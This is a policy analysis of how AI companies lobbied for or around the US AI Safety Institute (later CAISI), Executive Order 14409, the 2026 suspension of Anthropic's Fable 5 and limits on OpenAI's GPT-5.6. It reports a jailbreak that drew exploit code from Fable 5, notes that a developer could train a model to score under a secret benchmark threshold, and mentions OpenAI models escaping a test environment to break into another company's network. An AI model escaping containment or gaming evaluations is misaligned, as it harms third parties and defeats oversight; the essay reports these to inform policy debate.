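Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) did not name the institute but supported much of its work. Google called it "particularly valuable" for the government to evaluate models in areas where the government had unique expertise, such as weapons and cyberattacks. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations, do research on safeguards and help build a private testing industry.

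Google had a commercial reason to want an American tester. It proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of tests and other countries would accept the results. This would have spared Google from separate testing in every country, which Meta had complained about in 2024. Google could hardly ask other governments to rely on American tests if the US government had nobody who could run them credibly. But any competent American agency would have served this purpose, so Google had more reason to defend government testing than the institute itself.

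The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, spoke for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Response* (2025) backs voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after release, along with testing facilities at bodies such as Sandia National Laboratories. It names the British institute, recommending closer coordination with it, but never names the American one. Anthropic had asked for the American institute by name eight days earlier, so the forum probably left it out as a compromise among members, or because it judged that the name had become a liability in Washington.

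TechNet (2025) proposed tax incentives for voluntary safety testing and a preference in federal contracts for companies with existing agreements to advance outside testing for national security risks. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced such agreements. The contract preference would have been the kind of separate reward Olson described, because companies that stayed out of testing could not receive it. TechNet also asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards existed.

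The other large developers focused on other issues. Platformer reports that Meta spent most of its submission arguing for open models and never used the word "safety". PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarizes the main requests from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and lists none about the institute. The summary could have missed a minor request, but it would probably have included a prominent one.

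| Organization | How it referred to the US institute | What it asked for on testing | What else it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By name | Preserve the institute and build on its agreements | Tighter chip export controls; more energy |
| OpenAI | By name, as something to remake | Voluntary testing through one federal office | Relief from state laws |
| Google | Only as part of NIST and the Commerce Department | Voluntary tests that other countries would accept | Relief from state laws; more energy |
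| Frontier Model Forum | Only as part of NIST | Voluntary tests before and after release | Coordination with foreign testers |
| TechNet | Through its testing agreements | Contract preference and tax incentives for companies that take part | A moratorium on state frontier laws |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | No reported reference | No reported request | Energy (Amazon, Microsoft); freedom to release open models (Meta) |

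Trade associations avoided the institute's name in other ways. BSA, which represents software companies, had signed the April 2024 request for NIST funding. In May 2025 it recommended "maintaining a group of personnel focused on advancing AI science", probably referring to the institute's staff (BSA, 2025).

On May 15, Anthropic also joined a request to House appropriators for an additional $47.7 million for NIST's work on AI, and this request did name the institute. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a similar request in April 2024, but Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the 24 signers in 2025.

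Anthropic therefore came closest to showing that it would defend the institute under a hostile government. Its support required little sacrifice, and the other developers could have done the same with similarly little, but most didn't. They may have valued the institute less, worried more about offending the administration, or preferred to defend it in private.

### The new name and the Action Plan

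On June 3 Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had no power to limit anyone. The center kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

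Several of the center's tasks resembled what developers had requested in March. It became industry's main contact in government, much like OpenAI's proposed "front door". It would look for backdoors and malign influence in foreign models, as OpenAI had also suggested. It would also represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation, which Google had wanted the government to resist. Lutnick may have been following the companies' advice, but an administration that distrusted China and disliked European regulation could also have chosen these tasks by itself.

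Outsiders disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's "core mission" as continuing under a new name and credited support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. MacKenzie's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had lobbied for the institute, so it had some reason to call the outcome a success. OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed on as partners, and neither is known to have objected to the new brief.

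The White House published the Action Plan on July 23. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. In its response that day, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for the center and encouraged the administration "to continue to invest in CAISI". It also criticized the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, and it opposed stopping states from regulating AI if the federal government failed to act. Anthropic was evidently willing to disagree with the White House in public, but in this response it did not object to the center's narrower brief, and it recommended that the center concentrate on the most acute national security risks.

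Microsoft made its clearest statement much later, in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with both institutes and called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". Letting the government test its models was a larger commitment than signing a letter, but Microsoft made it when the White House was already turning back toward testing.

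### Why the risk framework had more defenders

In February 2026, ten trade groups wrote to Lutnick to defend NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The Action Plan had called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, and lobbyists feared a broader rewrite. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* lists the American Bankers Association, the Consumer Technology Association and TechNet among the signers. Car and cable industry groups, which had not campaigned for the testing institute, also signed.

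The framework has many more users than the institute's testing, which covered models from a handful of developers. Any business that uses AI can follow the framework, and many had built their internal rules around it. If a bank had spent $2 million on training and paperwork based on the framework, a rewrite would waste some of that money whatever other banks did, so the bank would have its own reason to oppose one. Banks and carmakers also pay trade associations to lobby for them, so they did not have to organize a campaign from scratch.

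The framework is also less threatening to companies than the center's tests, because a company applies it to itself. No government tester finds an embarrassing weakness or asks for more time before a launch. The framework is harder to replace as well. Without a common federal guide, a company that operates nationwide may have to follow several state ones, as the lobbyists warned.

The trade groups also risked little by defending the framework. They called it "the ideal vehicle" for carrying out the administration's priorities, much as the March 2025 signers had traced NIST's work to Trump's first term. The trade groups' letter is evidence that businesses will defend a tool they have paid to adopt, but not that they would do so if it meant a serious quarrel with the president.

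The center could gain similar allies if banks, hospitals and insurers made its tests part of how they buy AI. They would need to see its methods and at least some results, so its failure to publish research in 2026 made them less likely to adopt the tests.

### Why testing survived

Company support may help explain why the institute survived, but the companies' public efforts came too late to affect the first decisions. Trump had left the institute in place in January, and NIST had dismissed 73 people instead of 500 before the eight groups wrote to Lutnick. A court may have helped limit the cuts, since a federal judge had told the government's personnel office to rescind its instruction to fire probationary workers. The companies could still have influenced the June decision to keep testing, and they may have lobbied privately from the beginning.

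Security officials also had reasons to want the tests. In his June statement, Lutnick told the center to work with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. But no public record shows any of them asking him to save the institute. He might have given the center this role because they wanted it, or because national security was the easiest way to justify keeping the center.

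In a spending law of March 15, 2025, Congress kept a provision that let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, and several Republicans had sponsored bills to make the institute permanent. The provision did not require the spending, so Lutnick could have closed the institute without defying Congress. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would remove that choice by requiring the commerce secretary to establish the center within 60 days of enactment. The draft shows that the center had allies in Congress a year after the renaming, but not that they had affected Lutnick's decision.

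The new name surely made the center easier for Republicans to accept, as Senator Todd Young had anticipated when he offered to call the institute something else. It let Lutnick keep the tests without appearing to keep Biden's institute, but it doesn't explain why he wanted them. His praise for NIST in January suggests that he had a reason before any of the March letters arrived, though this is weak evidence at best because nominees often praise the agencies they hope to run.

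The risk framework had broader business support than the testing institute, and TechNet had recommended it as a model for policy in March 2025. The Action Plan nevertheless ordered NIST to revise the framework, while endorsing the center's evaluations. Agreement with the administration's aims, especially on security and China, therefore seems to have mattered more than the breadth of business support. The comparison is rough, because editing a document is a smaller step than closing an office, and the administration also changed the institute's mandate.

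The public evidence therefore rules out the March 10 letter as the reason the institute survived the winter, and makes broad business support an unlikely explanation for what followed. It cannot show whether private lobbying by developers, requests by security officials, or Lutnick's own preferences were responsible, since each would have produced much the same center in June. Commerce Department emails and meeting records from February to June 2025 could show who asked Lutnick to keep the testers, and whether any developer did so before he decided.

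## What changed when testing began to affect release dates

In 2025 developers had to decide whether to defend government testing from an administration that seemed to want less of it. By the summer of 2026 the same administration wanted more testing. Officials took one company's newest models off the market and restricted another's launch, using a power over releases that is probably the hardest condition for a developer to accept.

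The change followed Anthropic's April warning about Claude Mythos Preview. White House staff drafted an order on government review of such models and invited executives to a signing ceremony in May. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, who had left office by then, had phoned President Trump that morning and reportedly told him that people in the industry worried a "voluntary" review could become licensing. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed the government 30 days with a model, whereas an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90, according to TechTarget.

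### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, applies to "covered frontier models", a label that depends only on a model's hacking ability. The order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set the threshold for the label. The NSA's director decides which models reach it. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

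The same three bodies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on July 1 and everyone else on August 1 might have to give it to the government at the start of June.

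The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This stops officials from using that section to require licenses, but it does not limit powers they already had under other laws, such as export controls. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce this limit.

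The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, so the center's parent agency has an advisory role. The center kept its own agreements with developers, including the three it had signed in May, and those cover more than hacking. But administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to a June *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That instruction may explain the silence the Associated Press noticed in November.

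Companies got no relief from state laws in return for taking part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order does not mention preempting those laws and questioned whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates". Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, nevertheless welcomed what she called a "voluntary and phased approach".

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

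Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

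Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do this, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). They acted after Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, told them about a jailbreak that could expose Fable 5's hacking abilities. According to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

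Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company accepted the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new launches across the industry.

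Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, shutting down Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran this test itself, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the result.

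The American government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the model was still recalled three days after release. A developer that hoped early testing would make its launch dates more secure had good reason to be disappointed.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. The finding may have helped Anthropic's case, but no public document shows how much weight the department gave it.

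On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government evaluators, and provide a large amount of computing power.

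Commerce said it lifted the controls because of the company's commitments, including one to work with the government on how it releases future models. It reserved the right to bring back licensing requirements if Anthropic did not meet those commitments, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic had joined the testing program voluntarily in 2024, but after June 30 it could no longer withdraw without risking its right to sell the models.

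### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when the administration asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. Altman told employees in a memo that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model".

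OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

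OpenAI complied but publicly disagreed. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It called the limited release a short-term step toward wider availability and hoped to develop "a repeatable process for future model releases". Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had seen two weeks earlier what could happen to a company that refused a request, so there is reason to doubt that it consented freely.

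On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. OpenAI's compliance may have spared it a harsher order, but its case differs too much from Anthropic's to prove that. Anthropic's model was already in public use and the subject of a specific complaint, while OpenAI's was not yet generally available.

By July both companies and the government were praising their collaboration in public. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes a less orderly process in private, with threats of export controls and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another. On June 12 Anthropic complained that the government had not followed a fair and transparent process, but by June 30 it was writing of a "constructive resolution". It had its models back by then, so the softer language may reflect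 relief as much as caution.

### The unpublished framework

The order's deadline for the voluntary framework fell on August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that two days later the White House announced it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Officials briefed companies on August 4. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, although the order had directed agencies to design the framework with developers. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.

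The White House then decided to keep the document private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of potential participants would know the details. Smaller AI companies objected. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that Washington might be deciding in secret who gets a head start in the AI race. A start-up that could not read the rules would struggle to plan a launch around them or decide whether to volunteer.

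However, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt cheaper open models, which favors smaller companies. If the report is correct, the leading companies did not get the barrier that Stigler's theory predicts they would seek.

Attempts to obtain the White House's AI testing framework failed through the autumn. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On September 9, a coalition of advocates urged President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director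 declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the questions in the NSA's benchmark secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. UK AISI hides the details of its own methods for a similar reason. That argument doesn't cover the rest of the process, because a company can't cheat on a test by learning how to appeal the result, how long officials have to decide, or whether the rules forbid it to share a model with Britain. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, lists sharing with foreign governments among the points still unclear in October, a month after the White House asked two companies to hold models back from the British testers.

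### Whether the government had created a licensing system

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government sets standards models must meet, influences who can use them early and decides when the public may have them. He writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. He also argues that the export controls on Anthropic act as a threat to every other developer, which makes later requests hard to refuse.

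Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. He wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI when his criticism appeared in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) on June 26. Ball had predicted that the June order would create an involuntary licensing regime, and he now thought it had. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a license.

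Both men accept some of the government's reasons. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Ball told Politico the concerns were "100 percent legitimate", although he thought officials were probably overreacting. Ball's new job gave him an interest in OpenAI's freedom to launch models, but he had held this view of the order since it was signed.

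People who see the testing as a necessary security check point first to what the models can do. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. Five Democratic senators cited this in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) as a reason the government "cannot be passive". A delay of a few weeks can give banks and hospitals time to repair flaws that a new model would help criminals find. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to launch early, so it would be odd to leave the decision entirely to them. Officials could hardly wait for Congress to write a licensing law if they believed a dangerous model was already on sale.

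This argument justifies having an emergency power more than it justifies how officials used one in June. They gave Anthropic no written account of the danger, and the public has seen no evidence that Fable 5 added much to what attackers could already do. The senators, who supported serious action against misuse, worried that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice.

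Some critics suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department in court since February. But a grudge doesn't fully explain the administration's actions, because OpenAI also faced restrictions two weeks later and had no comparable dispute with the White House. The fix that Commerce accepted also directly addressed the reported jailbreak, as one would expect if officials were really worried about it.

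"Licensing" is a fair description of June and early July, when two leading developers needed approval to sell their newest models. It is less clear whether the label still fits. In June, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but both companies released new models in September. An ordinary license comes with published criteria and usually a way to appeal. Companies had neither in June, so in that respect they were worse off than under a formal licensing law.

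### What the companies asked for

On June 10, two days before it lost its own models, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which described when a government should be able to block a release (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had published a blueprint eight days earlier under which the testers could not stop a launch. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

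It offers legislators a range of options for stopping dangerous models. In one, a government agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer failed to complete or publish a required report or outside evaluation.
2. The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards on.

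The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several checks on this power. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, and it could not act on its own opinion of a model's danger. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. If disaster seemed imminent, it could impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless a court upheld it in time.

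Under these rules, a jailbreak report from Amazon would not have been enough by itself to keep Fable 5 off the market. Officials could perhaps have suspended the model for a few days, but they would have had to show a judge that an assessment had found a significant catastrophic risk. The design is quite favorable to developers. The outside evaluators' findings would determine whether the agency could act at all.

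The trade groups wanted predictability more than any particular design. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, saw a "real need for a formal process" and did not want releases to depend on one-off licenses. He told Politico that the industry was preparing a coordinated push for Washington to codify a framework through an executive order or legislation. One senior AI executive, speaking anonymously, complained of "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

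Like the executive, other industry sources spoke anonymously. Industry representatives told Politico they were afraid to press the White House for answers because it might respond with export controls or other blunt measures, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A policy adviser who works with large developers described them as "walking on eggshells". These sources have an interest in looser rules, but their fear is plausible because officials had just shown they could remove a product in an afternoon.

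Some people did complain openly. Defense One (2026) describes a "Free Fable" letter from more than 30 people, including representatives of Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom. Newsday counted over 100 security experts and company leaders on a letter that asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. Neither report names any of Anthropic's main rivals among the signers' employers. Those rivals may have feared retaliation, or they may have gained customers while Fable 5 was unavailable.

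### Whether coercion gives companies a reason to want a statute

A law could protect developers from sudden decisions by officials, and the June controls made the financial value of that protection obvious. Suppose a developer launches four major models a year and officials suspend one launch in ten. If each suspension lasts 18 days and costs $20 million a day, the developer loses $360 million per suspension, or an average of $144 million a year. A statute with published criteria and court review might cut the risk to one launch in 50, which would save the developer about $115 million a year. The $3 million campaign from the earlier example, with its five-point gain in the odds of success, would then be worth almost $6 million in the first year, so the developer should pay for it.

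Fear of retaliation can make lobbying no longer worthwhile. If a campaign irritated officials enough to raise the risk of suspension from 10 to 11 percent for each launch that year, the added risk would increase the campaign's cost by more than $14 million. The company would then need to expect the law to last longer than about three years for the campaign to be worthwhile. The risk of retaliation helps explain why Lekas, who speaks for an association, gave his name while executives at the companies didn't.

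Anthropic and OpenAI had both published proposals for federal law before June 12, so their interest in a statute did not originate in coercion. Anthropic had worked with officials on the June order for weeks and may have anticipated trouble, but it was already enthusiastic about regulation before then. The controls probably had more influence on companies and trade groups that had preferred no federal rules.

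A company seeking protection would also need the right kind of statute. A law that only established CAISI would leave the Commerce Department free to use export controls again. Even if CAISI found a model's safeguards excellent, as Anthropic says it did in June, another office in the same department could order the model off the market. An executive order of the kind Lekas would accept could require published procedures, but the president could change or ignore them. Conner wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on models but guarantee disclosure and access to the courts, whatever legal authority officials rely on. That would protect developers much better, but it might also give the government clearer power to stop them.

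The companies that received the August briefing have less reason than outsiders to push for the framework's publication, because they already know the rules. Secrecy may even help them compete with start-ups that have to guess what the rules are. They would still want protection from officials who disregard the framework, so they could end up campaigning for court review while doing little about secrecy.

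### What a secret test tells customers

Making tests compulsory may make them more credible. If every developer has to submit its major models, customers won't have to wonder about missing ones such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from the British testers before its launch. Companies would lose the little credit they got for volunteering.

Secret rules do more damage, because customers can learn from a pass only if they have some idea of what would have failed. The NSA's threshold is classified, and the order doesn't require anyone to announce a result. If a model goes on sale after the government has had it for 30 days, officials may have found it safe, asked for changes or run out of time. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the framework would hide the criteria, the participating companies and the reasoning behind each outcome.

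Customers must also consider whether politics affected the decision. In the earlier illustration, a model that passed the more lenient test had a 75 percent chance of having adequate safeguards. If half of all decisions depended on a company's standing with the White House, and officials cleared 60 percent of those models regardless of quality, the chance would drop to 62.5 percent. Customers can't know the true share of political decisions, so a cautious bank might give clearance even less weight.

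Anthropic could tell its customers that government researchers at CAISI had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. That should be a valuable endorsement, but the public learned of it from Anthropic's own post announcing that the product was back on sale, while CAISI was under instructions not to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept what AI produces on "institutional faith" alone, and the same objection applies to a safety finding that outsiders cannot read.

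Even a published result would help some customers little, because the review covers only hacking. A hospital could not use a well-documented clearance to judge whether a model gives accurate medical advice.

### Support for CAISI and for the wider regime

Before the order, three lobbyists said in POLITICO's *White House’s ‘lack of organization’ has AI lobbyists fretting* (2026) that they were fine with the government examining new models, provided that the process was voluntary and CAISI ran it. One added that the industry had always wanted CAISI as a first step, with more formal regulation only if that proved insufficient. The administration did not fully meet either condition, since the order put security agencies and the Treasury in charge and the June controls made it risky to refuse.

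| Organization | On CAISI | On the wider regime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cites its tests as support for Fable 5's safeguards; promises more help for government testers | Rejects the June controls; would let government block releases under a statute with safeguards |
| OpenAI | Proposed in June that it test models before release | Accepted a limited launch but opposed it as a lasting practice |
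| Three lobbyists quoted by POLITICO | Want it to run any review | Want review to stay voluntary |
| Software & Information Industry Association | No position reported in June | Wants a formal process in an order or a law |
| Business Software Alliance | No position reported in June | Welcomed the June order as voluntary and phased |

The conflict may have made CAISI more valuable to developers. The alternatives in 2025 had been a private evaluator or no American testing body, but in 2026 they were the NSA, a Treasury official or an export control letter late on a Friday afternoon. CAISI was a civilian office with technical staff and two years of working relationships with the companies, which looked attractive by comparison and gave developers a stronger reason to ask Congress to put it in charge of reviews.

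Developers would get little from a center that tested models while other officials made the decisions. Saving the center's budget would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner unless its findings influenced the Commerce Department. A developer worried about release dates might therefore use its goodwill to win over the White House or the NSA, or to seek a court review clause, instead of defending the center.

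No developer has yet had to decide whether to support CAISI after one of the center's findings stopped a launch. In June the Commerce Department and the White House held the power over releases, and the one CAISI finding that became public favored the company, so it was easy for companies to praise the center. A company's reaction would be better evidence of its support if CAISI had found Fable 5's safeguards weak and officials had kept the model off the market for that reason.
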